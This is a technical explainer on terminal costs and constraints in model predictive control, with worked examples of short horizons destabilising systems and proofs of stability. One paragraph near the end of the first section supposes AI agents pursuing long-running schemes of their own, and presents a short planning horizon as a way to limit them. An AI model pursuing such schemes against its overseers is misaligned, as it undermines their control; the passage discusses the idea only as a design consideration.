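# Terminal costs and terminal constraints in model predictive control, and what they imply for AI planners with a short horizon

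## What is model predictive control, and how does it treat the end of its horizon?

Model predictive control (MPC) steers a system by replanning at regular intervals. Each time, a computer measures the system, predicts how it would respond to different courses of action over a limited number of future steps, and selects the course with the lowest cost. It carries out only the first action of that course before measuring and planning again. The method was developed in refineries and chemical plants. *Teaching model predictive control* notes that engineers now also use it in power systems, robotics and aerospace.

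Each plan in model predictive control covers a fixed number of steps, and its cost leaves out whatever happens to the system afterwards. This hardly matters for some systems, but for others the best plan leaves necessary work until after its last step. The next plan does the same, and the system drifts away from its target. Control theorists have spent decades working out what to add at the end of the plan to prevent this, and some of their results are relevant to AI systems that plan ahead.

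### The planning problem

The state, x, is the set of numbers that describes the system at one moment, such as the temperatures and pressures in a reactor or the position and speed of a truck. The action, u, is whatever the controller can set, such as a valve opening or a steering angle. The dynamics are the rule x+ = f(x, u), which gives the next state, x+, from the current state and action.

Suppose a system's state is a single number x, with dynamics x+ = 2x + u and target x = 0. If u = 0, the state doubles at every step, so a small deviation grows until the controller counters it. A small tilt in a pole balanced on its end grows in much the same way.

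A stage cost ℓ(x, u) assigns a cost to each step. In the example it is x² + 10u², which weights squared effort ten times as heavily as squared deviation from zero. Holding the state at 1 takes u = −1 and therefore gives a stage cost of 11 per step. The horizon, N, is the number of future steps the planner considers. An optional terminal cost, F, is added for the last predicted state, x(N), to account for everything that comes afterwards. An optional terminal constraint requires x(N) to lie in a given set T, the terminal set.

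Grüne, in *Nominal Model Predictive Control*, states the planning problem in essentially this form. Choose the actions u(0), u(1), …, u(N−1) so as to minimise

ℓ(x(0), u(0)) + ℓ(x(1), u(1)) + … + ℓ(x(N−1), u(N−1)) + F(x(N))

subject to

- x(0) = the state just measured,
- x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)) for k = 0, …, N−1,
- x(k) in X and u(k) in U for k = 0, …, N−1,
- x(N) in T.

Here X and U are the sets of permitted states and actions. If a valve cannot open beyond 100 per cent, for example, U excludes any larger opening. If the designer wants no terminal conditions, F is zero everywhere and T contains every permitted state. The last predicted state, x(N), then adds nothing to the total cost, because the stage costs run only up to x(N−1).

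The controller works through a short loop:

1. Measure the current state.
2. Solve the planning problem for that state.
3. Apply the first action, u(0), and discard the rest.
4. At the next sampling time, return to step 1.

Because N stays the same on every pass, the end of the horizon moves forward one step each time, which is why the method is also called "receding horizon control."

Ideally N would be infinite, but the infinite-horizon problem is typically too hard to compute. *Analysis and design of model predictive control frameworks for dynamic operation* (Köhler, Müller and Allgöwer, 2023) presents MPC as a way of solving it approximately. Each extra step adds more actions to choose, and the computer has to finish choosing before it must act again. Forecasts also get worse with distance. If the measurement of x in the example is off by 0.01, the prediction for ten steps ahead is off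 by 0.01 × 2¹⁰, or about 10, so there is little point in optimising that step in detail.

### The plan and the closed loop

A plan is what the controller calculates at one moment. The closed loop is the system as it behaves when the controller repeatedly acts, observes and plans again. Its behavior can be very different from the plan, even with a perfect model and no disturbances.

The example starts at x = 1, with N = 4 and no terminal conditions. The table compares the states in the first plan with the states the system goes through.

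| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First plan | 1 | 0.84 | 1.15 | 2.10 | 4.20 |
| Closed loop | 1 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

The planned state diverges towards the end of the horizon because later actions affect fewer states that carry a cost. The last action, u(3), affects only x(4), which carries no cost, so the optimal choice is u(3) = 0. The action before it affects one state that carries a cost, so it is worth only a little effort. Early actions affect several such states and are worth more. The controller never carries out the end of the plan. One step later it makes a new four-step plan whose first action is again strong, so the state shrinks to 0.84 times its previous value at each step. With N = 3 or less, even the first action is too weak, and the closed loop also diverges.

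The closed loop differs from the plan because the end of the horizon moves at each replanning, so every new plan includes a step that the previous plan left out. If the end time stayed fixed, each new plan would repeat the remainder of the old one. *Solving Inverse Problems with Flow-based Models via Model Predictive Control* (2026), which applies the method to generative AI models, proves this.

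### What a good closed loop looks like

A closed loop is asymptotically stable, or "stable" for short, if a state that starts near the target stays near it and converges to it over time. The loop x+ = 0.84x from the table is stable, but the same system without control, x+ = 2x, is unstable.

Engineers usually prove stability with a Lyapunov function, which is a function of the state that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and that falls at every step. For the system x+ = 0.84x, x² works because it falls by about 29 per cent per step. Stored energy plays this role in a mechanical system with friction. The approach is attractive because it doesn't require calculating the system's trajectory.

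The value function gives the lowest total cost attainable from each state onwards. The name can mislead because, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out, the function measures a state's cost rather than how valuable it is, so high values are bad. If the example runs for one step with no terminal cost, its value function is x², because the best action is to do nothing and incur only the cost of the present deviation. In stability proofs for MPC, the value function of the N-step problem usually serves as the Lyapunov function.

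Limits on the actions bring in two more ideas. Suppose that u in the example must lie between −1 and 1. From x = 1 the strongest correction gives 2 − 1 = 1, so the controller can just hold the state there. From x = 1.2 the best it can reach is 1.4, and the state grows from then on whatever the controller does. The interval from −1 to 1 is therefore an invariant set, a set of states in which permitted actions can keep the system forever. (Some texts say "control invariant" or "viable".)

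Recursive feasibility is the guarantee that if the planning problem has a solution now, it will have one at every later step. Without it, a controller can work normally for a while and then have no permitted plan. Suppose the example also requires x to stay between −10 and 10, with N = 3 and no terminal constraint. At x = 1.2 the planning problem has a solution. But even under full correction, the state goes on to 1.4, 1.8, 2.6 and 4.2. From 4.2 the next two states are at best 7.4 and 13.8, so every three-step plan breaks the limit. This violation was already unavoidable at 1.2, but the planner could not detect it there because it lay beyond the three-step horizon.

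### Bellman's principle and the perfect terminal cost

In the 1950s, the mathematician Richard Bellman stated the central principle of optimal control, which is that from any point along an optimal plan, the rest of the plan is optimal for the state at that point. This is true because if another continuation from that state had a lower cost, attaching it to the first part of the plan would give a total cost below the optimum, which is impossible.

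Write V∞(x) for the value function over an unlimited future. The principle turns into an equation:

V∞(x) = minimum over u of [ ℓ(x, u) + V∞(f(x, u)) ].

The best total cost from a state is the cost of one step plus the best total cost from the next state. Applying this equation N times, each time to the last term, turns the right-hand side into N stage costs plus V∞(x(N)), which is the MPC problem with F = V∞. A planner with this terminal cost therefore solves the infinite-horizon problem exactly for every N ≥ 1. *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (2026) describes V∞ as containing exactly the information the planner lacks about the time after step N.

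We can check this for the example, with no limits on u, by trying V∞(x) = px² for some number p. Bellman's equation then sets px² equal to the minimum over u of x² + 10u² + p(2x + u)². The best action is u = −2px/(10 + p), and substituting it gives p = 1 + 40p/(10 + p), or p² − 31p − 10 = 0. A sum of squares cannot be negative, so p is the positive root, about 31.3. The best action is therefore u = −1.52x, which takes the state to 0.48x.

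With the shortest possible horizon, N = 1, a planner without a terminal cost minimises x² + 10u², chooses u = 0, and lets the state double. With the terminal cost F(x) = 31.3x², it minimises the expression above and chooses u = −1.52x, the best action for an infinite horizon. The plan and the closed loop then also coincide, because each new plan agrees with the last one.

The truck paper points out that if the planner discounts later steps, the result requires the stage costs, the terminal cost and V∞ to use the same discount factor. V∞ must also account for any constraints that apply after the horizon, which usually makes it impossible to calculate exactly. In the example, the formula no longer holds once u is limited to between −1 and 1. From x = 1, the controller can then hold the state but never bring it back, so the infinite-horizon cost is infinite.

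A planner that already had the perfect terminal cost, V∞, could find the best action by looking one step ahead and would hardly need a longer plan. V∞ is easy to compute for linear dynamics with a quadratic cost and no constraints, but *Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation for Model Predictive Control* (2025) states that it is intractable in general, then turns to approximations. Without discounting, Bellman's equation does not determine V∞ uniquely, because adding a constant to one solution gives another. The paper therefore also requires V∞ to be zero wherever the system can rest at no cost.

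### A short history

Grüne traces MPC in its present form to Propoi, who in 1963 proposed using linear programming to control sampled systems. Others reinvented the idea several times that decade, but it had little effect because computers were too slow. The process industries took it up in the 1970s. Charles Cutler, an engineer at Shell, had proposed a version called dynamic matrix control in a 1969 thesis proposal. Skogestad and Adams (2025), in *Origins of Dynamic Matrix Control*, report that a strike in 1973 kept Cutler locked in a New Orleans refinery for three or four months, where he ran the catalytic cracking unit and was free to test the algorithm on it. Shell's engineers did not present it publicly until 1979. Rawlings (2013), in *Model Predictive Control*, reproduces a 2003 count of 4,542 industrial applications, 1,985 of them in refining. The early industrial literature did not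 establish whether MPC was stable. In 1988 Keerthi and Gilbert proved stability for constrained nonlinear systems whose plans must end exactly at the target. During the 1990s theorists relaxed that requirement by letting plans end anywhere in a larger terminal set and adding a terminal cost. Mayne, Rawlings, Rao and Scokaert (2000), in *Constrained model predictive control*, unified this work under a common set of conditions, which remains the standard framework.

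### Three remedies, and the same cut-off in AI

A designer therefore has three ways to deal with a plan that ends too early. The first is a terminal cost that approximates V∞ well enough. The second is a terminal constraint, which typically requires the plan to end in an invariant set around the target where a simple, known controller can take over. Köhler and colleagues explain that these two work well together because the finite plan followed by the simple controller forms a permitted plan for the infinite future, and the terminal cost accounts for the controller's part. The third is to lengthen the horizon without adding a terminal cost or constraint. Grüne gives conditions under which the closed loop is stable once N is large enough, though how large N must be depends on the system and the choice of stage cost.

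AI planners also have a limited horizon, for the same reasons. A search through possible actions has to stop somewhere, and a learned model of the world tends to become less accurate with each predicted step. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) surveys designs that combine MPC with reinforcement learning, the training of systems by trial and reward. These designs plan over N steps and add a terminal value function, which usually has to be learned from data.

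Designers of AI agents may have another reason to choose a short horizon, one that doesn't really arise in a refinery. They may want an agent to be indifferent to the distant future so that it is less likely to pursue long-running schemes of its own. A terminal cost close to V∞ would defeat that purpose, because it would make the agent take the distant future into account again.

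## How can a plan that is optimal over a short horizon destabilise a system?

In 1960 Rudolf Kalman warned that engineers often assumed, "tacitly and incorrectly", that an optimal control law must make a system stable. Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl quote the warning in their textbook on MPC. An optimal control law minimises a cost, and that cost covers only what the designer put into it. If the stage cost for the system x+ = 2x + u were only 10u², applying no control (u = 0) would have zero cost and so be optimal over any horizon, but the state would double at every step.

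Penalising every deviation as well as effort removes that flaw, and over an infinite horizon this is enough to stabilise the system. Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl prove this for linear systems with quadratic costs and no constraints, provided the system is controllable, meaning that some sequence of actions can take it from any state to any other. The total future cost is then finite, and it falls at each step by that step's stage cost. Because the total can't fall below zero, the stage costs must shrink towards zero, and the state shrinks with them.

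Over a finite horizon this argument breaks down, because the step that each replanning adds may cost more than the controller has just paid.

### One system at several horizons

The system x+ = 2x + u with stage cost x² + 10u² shows how this works in numbers. There is no terminal cost and, for now, no limit on u. A planner with horizon N chooses its first action by adding the cost of the current step to the lowest possible cost of the N − 1 steps that follow. Because the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic, the cost of those later steps is P times the square of the next state, for some number P. The best action therefore has the same form as for the infinite horizon, u = −2Px/(10 + P), and the next state is

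2x + u = 20x/(10 + P).

Every replanning uses the same horizon length, so P is constant and the closed loop multiplies the state by 20/(10 + P) at every step.

We find P by working backwards from the end of the plan, where no steps remain and P is 0. Each earlier step changes P to 1 + 40P/(10 + P), by the same substitution that gave the infinite-horizon value function. The sequence runs 0, 1, 4.64, 13.67, 24.10 and so on towards 31.3.

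| Horizon N | P | First action from x = 1 | Factor per step | State after 10 steps from x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.18 | 1.82 | 395 |
| 3 | 4.64 | −0.63 | 1.37 | 22.7 |
| 4 | 13.67 | −1.16 | 0.845 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 24.10 | −1.41 | 0.586 | 0.005 |
| Infinite | 31.3 | −1.52 | 0.484 | 0.0007 |

The state diverges when the factor is above 1, so the shortest stabilising horizon is 4. The factor drops below 1 exactly when P exceeds the weight on effort, which is 10. When P is lower, the steps left in the plan contain too little future cost to justify an action strong enough to stop the growth.

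With N = 2 and x = 1, the planner chooses a weak action, −0.18, which leads to a cost of 4.6 over the two steps. The infinite-horizon action, −1.52, would cost 24.2 over the same two steps, because the effort comes within them and most of the benefit comes later. The weak action would be right if the process ended after two steps. Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl make the same point about batch processes, for which stability is irrelevant. But this process continues, and the postponed work grows. The N = 2 controller incurs a cost of about 68 in its first four steps, more than twice the 31.3 that the infinite-horizon controller incurs over all future steps.

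The failure of the stability argument is also visible in these numbers. At N = 2 and x = 1, the lowest cost of the plan is 4.6. The first step accounts for 1.3 of this, which leaves 3.3. The controller then plans again from x = 1.82, and the step newly included in the horizon adds 12.0, so the total rises to 15.3. At N = 4, the total starts at 24.1. The first step removes 14.3 and the new step adds only 7.4, so the total falls to 17.2. It keeps falling by the same proportion at each step, so it works as a Lyapunov function.

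The threshold of four steps is specific to this cost function. If the weight on effort is below 1, two steps are enough, and if it is 100, the planner needs six. A lower weight on effort makes this system easier to stabilise with a short horizon, but that is not true of every system.

### A stable plant made unstable

The system above is unstable without control, so a weak controller merely fails to stabilise it. A short horizon can also destabilise a system that is stable on its own. Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl construct an example in which a short-horizon controller drives a plant away from a target it would return to if left alone.

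The plant has one internal quantity, w, which follows the rule

w(k+1) = (4/3)w(k) − (2/3)w(k−1) + u(k).

The system's state consists of the two latest values of w. With u = 0, w oscillates and dies away, shrinking by about 18 per cent per step on average. The designer cares mainly about the output y(k) = w(k−1) − (2/3)w(k). The stage cost is y² plus two tiny terms, 0.001 times the squared size of the state and 0.001u². The textbook also penalises the last predicted state, with the same weights as earlier states. This has the same effect as one extra step, so the textbook's N = 5 corresponds to N = 6 in the table above.

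At N = 5 the largest eigenvalue of the closed loop is 1.307, so a typical deviation eventually grows by about 31 per cent per step. At N = 7 the eigenvalue is 0.989, so the closed loop is stable, but it takes more than 60 steps to halve a deviation that would halve in about four if the controller did nothing. For an infinite horizon the eigenvalue is 0.664.

The instability arises because u at first moves y in the opposite direction to its eventual effect. If the controller raises u by 1 and keeps it there, y first falls by 0.67. After two steps y is still 0.56 below where it started, after three it is roughly back, and it finally settles 1 higher. To lower y quickly, the controller must therefore raise u, which eventually raises y. A short horizon includes the early fall but leaves out much of the later rise, so the early fall dominates the plan. When y rises, the controller responds with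 another, larger increase in u, again in the wrong direction.

Control engineers trace this behavior to an "unstable zero". To hold the output y at exactly zero, the controller has to make the internal state w grow by 50 per cent at each step. Starting from w = 1, w reaches 7.6 after five steps, but the first five stage costs add up to only 0.08. Ten steps after the start, the stage cost for a single step is about 6, so a five-step plan leaves out nearly all of the cost of this growth.

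Only the two tiny penalties restrain the growth. Without them, the optimal plan would hold y at zero from the next step onwards, and w would grow by 50 per cent per step at every horizon. Köhler and colleagues report the general result that if a system has an unstable zero and the designer penalises only the output and the effort, then for any finite horizon there is a penalty on effort small enough to make the closed loop unstable. In x+ = 2x + u, by contrast, a smaller penalty on effort helped. A designer therefore can't tell from a short-horizon controller's instability alone whether to lower or raise the penalty on effort.

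Lengthening the horizon can also make a stable system unstable, even though longer horizons do better in the two systems so far and an infinite horizon gives stability under standard conditions. *Stability and performance analysis of NMPC* (Köhler and colleagues, 2021), a study of MPC for nonlinear systems, gives a linear example in which six masses are joined in a row by springs and dampers, with the first attached to a wall. The controller pushes on the last mass to bring the first to its target position. Without control, the chain comes to rest. Under MPC with no terminal cost, it is unstable at N = 2, stable at N = 3, and unstable again at N = 4 and N = 5.

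With N = 5, the masses at first move almost exactly as they would under an optimal controller. Small oscillations then build up until the controller is switching back and forth between full force in one direction and full force in the other. An engineer who tuned the controller by trial and ran only a short simulation would probably have approved the design. *Verifying performance, stability, and feasibility of inexact non-linear model predictive controllers* (2026) reports a related result for an inverted pendulum, a pole that the controller must keep upright. The controller plans with a linear approximation of the pendulum, and lengthening its horizon to six steps did not guarantee stability.

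### The point of no return

So far u has no limit, so an engineer could still stop x+ = 2x + u from diverging. If they noticed the problem at x = 1,000 and switched to a longer horizon, the state would return to zero, though the correction would need large inputs.

If u is again restricted to between −1 and 1, no controller can bring back a state that has gone above 1 or below −1, however far ahead it plans, because the distance beyond the limit doubles at every step even with the largest allowed correction.

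A planner with N = 2 at x = 0.9 chooses u = −0.16, well within the limits, and the state moves to 1.64. Even with full force from then on, the state grows to 2.27, 3.55 and 6.09. Yet the system was still recoverable at 0.9. Full force would have taken it to 0.8, then 0.6, then 0.2, and a last action of −0.4 would have brought it to zero. Over two steps, the plan that starts with full force costs 11.5 and the planner's own plan costs 3.8, so the planner lowers its two-step cost by 7.7 but makes recovery impossible.

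Starting close to the target only delays the failure. From x = 0.1, the N = 2 controller takes the state past 1 at the fourth step. A planner with N = 4 applies full force at 0.9, which moves the state to 0.8, and then recovers.

Boccia, Grüne and Worthmann (2014), in *Stability and feasibility of state constrained MPC without stabilizing terminal constraints*, use this system with the same limits on u. They point out that the infinite-horizon cost is finite only for states strictly between −1 and 1. If there is no limit on x, however, a permitted plan exists from every state, so the optimiser never reports an error. At 1.64, 100 or a million, it still returns a valid plan that is optimal over its horizon. Recursive feasibility therefore holds even when the system can no longer be stabilised, so it can't be used to detect the failure.

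Another example from Boccia and colleagues shows how hard it can be to operate near such a boundary. It has two state variables, the second of which follows the doubling rule above and must stay between −1 and 1. The two actions share a budget, as their sizes may add up to at most 1. The cost function penalises deviations in the first variable 100 times as heavily as deviations in the second, and effort on the second 100 times as heavily as effort on the first. A planner with too short a horizon can therefore use the shared budget on the first variable while the second approaches its limit.

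Boccia and colleagues computed the shortest horizon that still brings the system to its target, with the first variable starting at 0.5.

| Starting value of the second variable | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.9999 | 0.99999 | 0.999999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest stabilising horizon | 6 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 |

From 0.999 onwards, each tenfold reduction in the distance to the boundary requires three more steps. This roughly matches the dynamics, because even at full force the distance from the boundary can only double per step, and a tenfold increase takes a little over three doublings. At the boundary no horizon is long enough, which is one reason designers often require each plan to end in a set of states from which recovery remains possible.

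### Four water tanks

*Nonlinear Model Predictive Control of a Four Tank System* (Raff, Huber and colleagues, 2006) reports an experimental study of the stability of MPC on a plant with two pumps and four water tanks. Pump 1 feeds lower tank 1 and upper tank 4, which drains into lower tank 2. Pump 2 feeds lower tank 2 and upper tank 3, which drains into lower tank 1. Water leaves each tank faster when the level is higher, so if the pumps run at constant rates, all four levels settle without a controller.

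MPC without terminal conditions can nevertheless destabilise this plant if the horizon is too short, and control theorists have since used it as a test case. Köhler and Allgöwer (2021), in *Stability and performance in MPC using a finite-tail cost*, take the plant's equations, limits and target levels from Raff and colleagues. They call it a standard example of a system that is not simple to control, though it might seem so because it is slow and stable.

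The crossed pipes create an unstable zero when the cost mainly covers the two lower levels. Suppose upper tank 3 is slightly too full. It drains faster into tank 1, so the controller turns down pump 1 to hold tank 1's level steady. Pump 1 also feeds tank 4, so tank 4's level drops and less water drains from it into tank 2. The controller compensates by turning up pump 2, which also adds more water to tank 3. If the pumps send most of their water to the upper tanks, each round of corrections is larger than the last. The two lower levels can stay on target for some time while one upper tank fills and the other empties, much as y stayed at zero in the textbook example while w grew.

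In simulations of the plant, this happens even when the horizon isn't especially short. In *Stability and performance analysis of NMPC*, the controller plans 14 steps of three seconds each, or 42 seconds ahead, and still fails to hold the target levels. *On the design of terminal ingredients for data-driven MPC* (2021) uses a linear approximation of the plant and a horizon of 15 steps. The closed loop is unstable without a terminal cost, but the same controller reaches its target reliably when one is added.

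*Data-Driven Model Predictive Control with Stability and Robustness Guarantees* (2019) controls the tanks using predictions made directly from measured data. Without terminal constraints, the levels diverge whether the controller replans after every step or carries out several planned actions first. A large enough penalty on effort stabilises the tanks. This is consistent with the unstable zero being the cause, because the penalty discourages the growing corrections.

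A designer can also penalise the levels of all four tanks, so that divergence in the upper ones counts against a plan within the horizon. *Stability and performance analysis of NMPC* tests two designs that do this and add a heavy weight at the end of the plan. Both stabilise the plant, but the design with the higher penalty on all four levels needs only 10 steps, compared with 23 for the other. However, it keeps the two lower tanks much less accurately on target.

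## How does a terminal cost restore stability?

With no terminal conditions, the usual stability argument fails because the step that each replanning adds may cost more than the step the controller has just taken. A suitable terminal cost fixes this by including the cost of what comes after the plan's last step in the plan's total. When the horizon moves forward, the cost of the new step replaces part of the terminal cost, so the total doesn't rise.

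The terminal cost F can restore stability without equalling V∞, the true cost over an infinite horizon. A weaker condition is enough, and engineers can often check it before the controller runs.

### The descent condition

Let F be zero at the target and never negative. The requirement, as Grüne states it, is that for every state x in the terminal set T there is a permitted action v that keeps the next state in T and satisfies

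F(f(x, v)) ≤ F(x) − ℓ(x, v).

From any state in the terminal set T, then, the system can take a step that stays in T and lowers F by at least the stage cost of that step. If it keeps taking such steps, the total future stage cost is at most the value of F at the starting state. Staying in T makes it an invariant set, which also gives recursive feasibility.

A planner with no terminal conditions cannot meet this requirement. If F is zero everywhere, the inequality reduces to ℓ(x, v) ≤ 0, which cannot hold away from the target when the stage cost penalises every deviation.

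### Why the planner's cost falls at every step

V_N(x) is the lowest cost of an N-step plan from x, including the terminal cost. Suppose the best plan from x has actions u(0), …, u(N−1) and predicted states x(1), …, x(N), with x(N) in T. The proof compares this plan with one the planner could use one step later.

1. The controller applies u(0). If the model is exact and nothing disturbs the system, the next state is x(1), as predicted.
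2. The old plan still has N−1 unused actions. Append the action v that the descent condition provides for x(N). This gives a permitted N-step plan from x(1) that again ends in T.
3. Compared with the old plan, the extended plan no longer contains ℓ(x, u(0)) or F(x(N)), but it adds ℓ(x(N), v) and F(f(x(N), v)). By the descent condition, these two additions come to at most F(x(N)). The extended plan therefore costs at most V_N(x) − ℓ(x, u(0)).
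4. The planner looks for the cheapest plan from x(1), which can't cost more than the extended one.

It follows that

V_N(x(1)) ≤ V_N(x) − ℓ(x, u(0)).

The planner's optimal cost, V_N, thus falls at every step by at least that step's stage cost. V_N is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, so it serves as a Lyapunov function. The full proof also needs an upper bound on V_N that shrinks to zero as the state approaches the target. This bound ensures that a system starting close to the target stays close.

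The controller may never apply v. The proof uses that action only to show that a good enough plan exists. The argument does not depend on the length of the horizon, so the guarantee holds even for N = 1, provided that a permitted plan exists at the start.

The planner also does not have to find the best plan, because step 4 only requires the new plan's cost to be no higher than that of the extended old plan. Chen and Allgöwer (1998), in *A Quasi-Infinite Horizon Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Scheme with Guaranteed Stability*, point this out because solvers for nonlinear problems often run out of time or find a plan that is only locally best. If the solver starts each search from the extended old plan and never accepts a worse one, the closed loop remains stable, though it may perform less well. Jadbabaie, Yu and Hauser (2001), in *Unconstrained receding-horizon control of nonlinear systems*,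 also require only an improvement at each step.

Summing the inequality over all future steps shows that the total closed-loop cost is at most V_N at the starting state, which is the cost of the first plan. Without a terminal cost, there is no such bound. In the example x+ = 2x + u, the first plan of the N = 2 planner had a cost of 4.6, but the closed loop accumulated a cost of about 68 in four steps.

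### Control Lyapunov functions and the true future cost

An ordinary Lyapunov function decreases along the path of a system whose behavior is already fixed. F has a weaker property, because at each state some action decreases it but others may increase it. Control theorists call such a function a control Lyapunov function. In work on MPC, the term usually also means that the decrease is at least as large as the stage cost.

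The descent condition implies that F is at least as large as the true future cost. Along a path from x whose actions satisfy the condition, F at each state is at least the stage cost plus F at the next state. After k steps, F(x) is therefore at least the sum of the k stage costs plus F at the state reached. Since F is never negative, F(x) is at least the sum of all the stage costs along the path. V∞(x) is the lowest such sum over all permitted paths, so F(x) ≥ V∞(x). By Bellman's equation, V∞ itself meets the descent condition with equality, so it is the smallest terminal cost that meets the condition.

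However, it is not enough for the terminal cost to be at least V∞. In the example, where V∞ is 31.32x², a terminal cost that equals 31.32x² at x = 1 and 100x² everywhere else is never below V∞. But from x = 1, the stage cost plus the new terminal cost exceeds 31.32 for every action. Jadbabaie and colleagues therefore ask for an "(incremental) upper bound" on the cost, meaning one that holds from each step to the next.

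The descent condition also makes the planner's optimal cost fall, rather than rise, as the horizon gets longer. With F = 100x², which meets the condition, the optimal cost from x = 1 is 37.4 for N = 1, then 32.6, 31.6 and 31.4 for N = 2, 3 and 4. It falls because F overestimates the cost beyond the horizon, and each added step replaces part of that estimate with an exact calculation. With no terminal cost, the optimal cost rises from 1 to 24.1 over the same horizons, because each added step includes costs that the planner had left out. Both sequences approach 31.3 as N grows.

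### A terminal weight that is too small or too large

We can see how accurate F needs to be from the shortest horizon, N = 1, with F(x) = px² and no limit on u. As before, the next state is 20x/(10 + p), and the lowest cost of the plan is (1 + 40p/(10 + p))x².

The descent condition requires this cost to be no larger than px², which means p ≥ 31.32. The condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary, because the closed-loop state converges to zero for every p above 10, including values below 31.32, where the proof doesn't apply.

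| Terminal weight p | Factor per step | Cost of first plan from x = 1 | Closed-loop cost from x = 1 | Closed-loop cost relative to optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.33 | 14.3 | Infinite | – |
| 10.5 | 0.976 | 21.5 | 238.5 | 7.6 |
| 15 | 0.80 | 25.0 | 42.8 | 1.37 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 27.7 | 33.8 | 1.08 |
| 31.32 | 0.48 | 31.3 | 31.3 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 37.4 | 35.2 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 40.6 | 40.2 | 1.28 |

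Stability alone does not guarantee good performance. At p = 10.5 the loop is stable, but the state shrinks by only 2.4 per cent per step, and the total cost is 7.6 times the optimum. This cannot be seen from the first plan, whose predicted cost is 21.5, while the actual total is 238.5. From p = 31.32 upwards, the first plan's predicted cost is an upper bound on the actual total, as the proof requires.

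If the weight is too large, the planner uses too much control effort to bring the state down quickly. At p = 1,000 it applies −1.98 from x = 1, where −1.52 would be best, and nearly cancels the deviation in a single step. The extra cost is limited in this system, because as p grows the action approaches u = −2x, which takes the state to zero in one step for a total cost of 41, or 31 per cent above the optimum. But the cost grows without limit as p falls towards 10, so a designer unsure of the right weight here would do better to err on the high side.

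A longer horizon also reduces the harm from an excessive weight. With p = 1,000, the excess cost falls from 28 per cent at N = 1 to 1.2 per cent at N = 2 and less than 0.1 per cent at N = 3. *Stability and performance analysis of NMPC* proves a general bound in which the harm from a large terminal cost decays exponentially with N. The paper also criticises several methods that use a large terminal cost to achieve stability, because they include no analysis of its effect on performance.

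A heavy terminal weight doesn't always ensure stability at short horizons. The same paper considers a simple terminal cost, the size of the last predicted deviation multiplied by a large number. This is guaranteed to work with short horizons if, from every state, some action can keep that measure of size from growing over the next step. The running example has such an action, u = −2x. Other systems may have to move further from the target before they can return to it, and raising the weight has limited benefit for them. For the chain of six masses and springs, adding this kind of weight hardly changed the horizon needed for a stability guarantee.

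If the action u must lie between −1 and 1, F = 31.32x² meets the descent condition only for states between −0.66 and 0.66, where the action −1.52x stays within the limits. Raising the weight from 31.32 to 100 extends the interval to about ±0.94. A larger weight therefore allows plans to end further from the target but worsens performance close to it.

The smaller weight has its own advantage, because 31.32x² equals V∞ exactly within its interval. *Toward infinite-horizon optimality in nonlinear model predictive control* (Hu and Linnemann, 2002) presents a scheme whose closed loop is optimal over an infinite horizon if the terminal cost equals V∞ near the target. A planner at x = 0.9 with N = 2 and F = 31.32x² chooses full force twice. Its plan goes from 0.9 to 0.8 to 0.6 and ends where F is exact, so it is optimal over an infinite horizon. The N = 2 planner with no terminal cost chose −0.16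 from the same state, which made recovery impossible.

### Building a terminal cost from a linear model

For a linear system with quadratic costs and no active limits, V∞ comes from the Riccati equation, which is Bellman's equation written for quadratic functions. The equation that gave p = 31.32 in the running example is the case with one state variable. With several state variables, p becomes a matrix, and standard software solves the equation quickly.

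Most plants are nonlinear, but a linear model often describes them well near the target. The standard method, described by Krener (2019) in *Adaptive Horizon Model Predictive Control and Al'brekht's Method*, is to linearise the dynamics at the target, solve the Riccati equation and use the resulting quadratic function as F. The solution also gives a linear controller that can supply the action v in the descent condition.

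However, nobody knows in advance how far from the target this F remains valid, and Krener notes that computing the region is very difficult for systems with more than two or three state variables. One of the two remedies Krener suggests is to extend the quadratic function with higher-order terms from a Taylor series, which can make the valid region larger. Krener's code computed the terminal cost up to sixth-order terms in 0.12 seconds on a laptop. Cutting off the series can make the function negative far from the target, which would lead a solver to favour plans that end there, so Krener adds terms that keep the function positive.

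Krener also suggests testing each plan while the controller runs. The computer simulates some further steps from the plan's last state under the linear controller, and checks that each step lowers F by a sufficient amount and breaks no limit. If the plan passes, the planner shortens its horizon by one step for the next round. If it fails, the planner lengthens the horizon and, if there is time, solves the problem again. Passing is good evidence, but not proof, that the plan ended in the valid region.

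Krener also warns against overvaluing an exact match with V∞. When the aim is to hold a target, the designer picks the stage cost as a tool, so a controller that is slightly suboptimal for that cost may still hold the target well. The match matters more when the stage cost measures real expenses. *Stabilization of strictly pre-dissipative nonlinear receding horizon control by terminal costs* (Grüne and Zanon, 2026) studies how terminal costs can restore stability in that setting.

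### The quasi-infinite horizon

Chen and Allgöwer gave a method for constructing a quadratic terminal cost together with a region in which it provably meets the descent condition for the nonlinear system. They called the result a quasi-infinite horizon, because the planner optimises a finite number of actions but its cost bounds the cost of an infinite future. The construction takes place before the controller starts, in four steps:

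1. Linearise the system at the target and find a linear controller that stabilises it.
2. Calculate a quadratic function F for the linear system under this controller, but pretend that the system converges more slowly than it does. This makes F larger than the linear system needs and leaves a margin for errors in the linear model.
3. Find the largest region of the form F(x) ≤ α in which the linear controller respects the limits on the actions.
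4. Shrink the region until the errors of the linear model fit within the margin everywhere inside it.

Inside the final region, the linear controller keeps the state there and lowers F by at least the stage cost. This controller is used only to calculate F and the region. It never runs the plant, because the planner continues to optimise even when the state is close to the target.

Chen and Allgöwer tried the method on an unstable nonlinear system with two state variables and an input limited to a size of 2. The input limit alone would have allowed a region with α = 12.5. A crude bound on the errors of the linear model reduced α to 0.025, but a more careful check by numerical optimisation raised it to 0.7, which gives a region with 28 times the area. Widening the margin enlarged the region at first, but as the margin approached its maximum, the region shrank again and F grew very quickly.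 Chen and Allgöwer warn that such a strong terminal penalty may harm performance.

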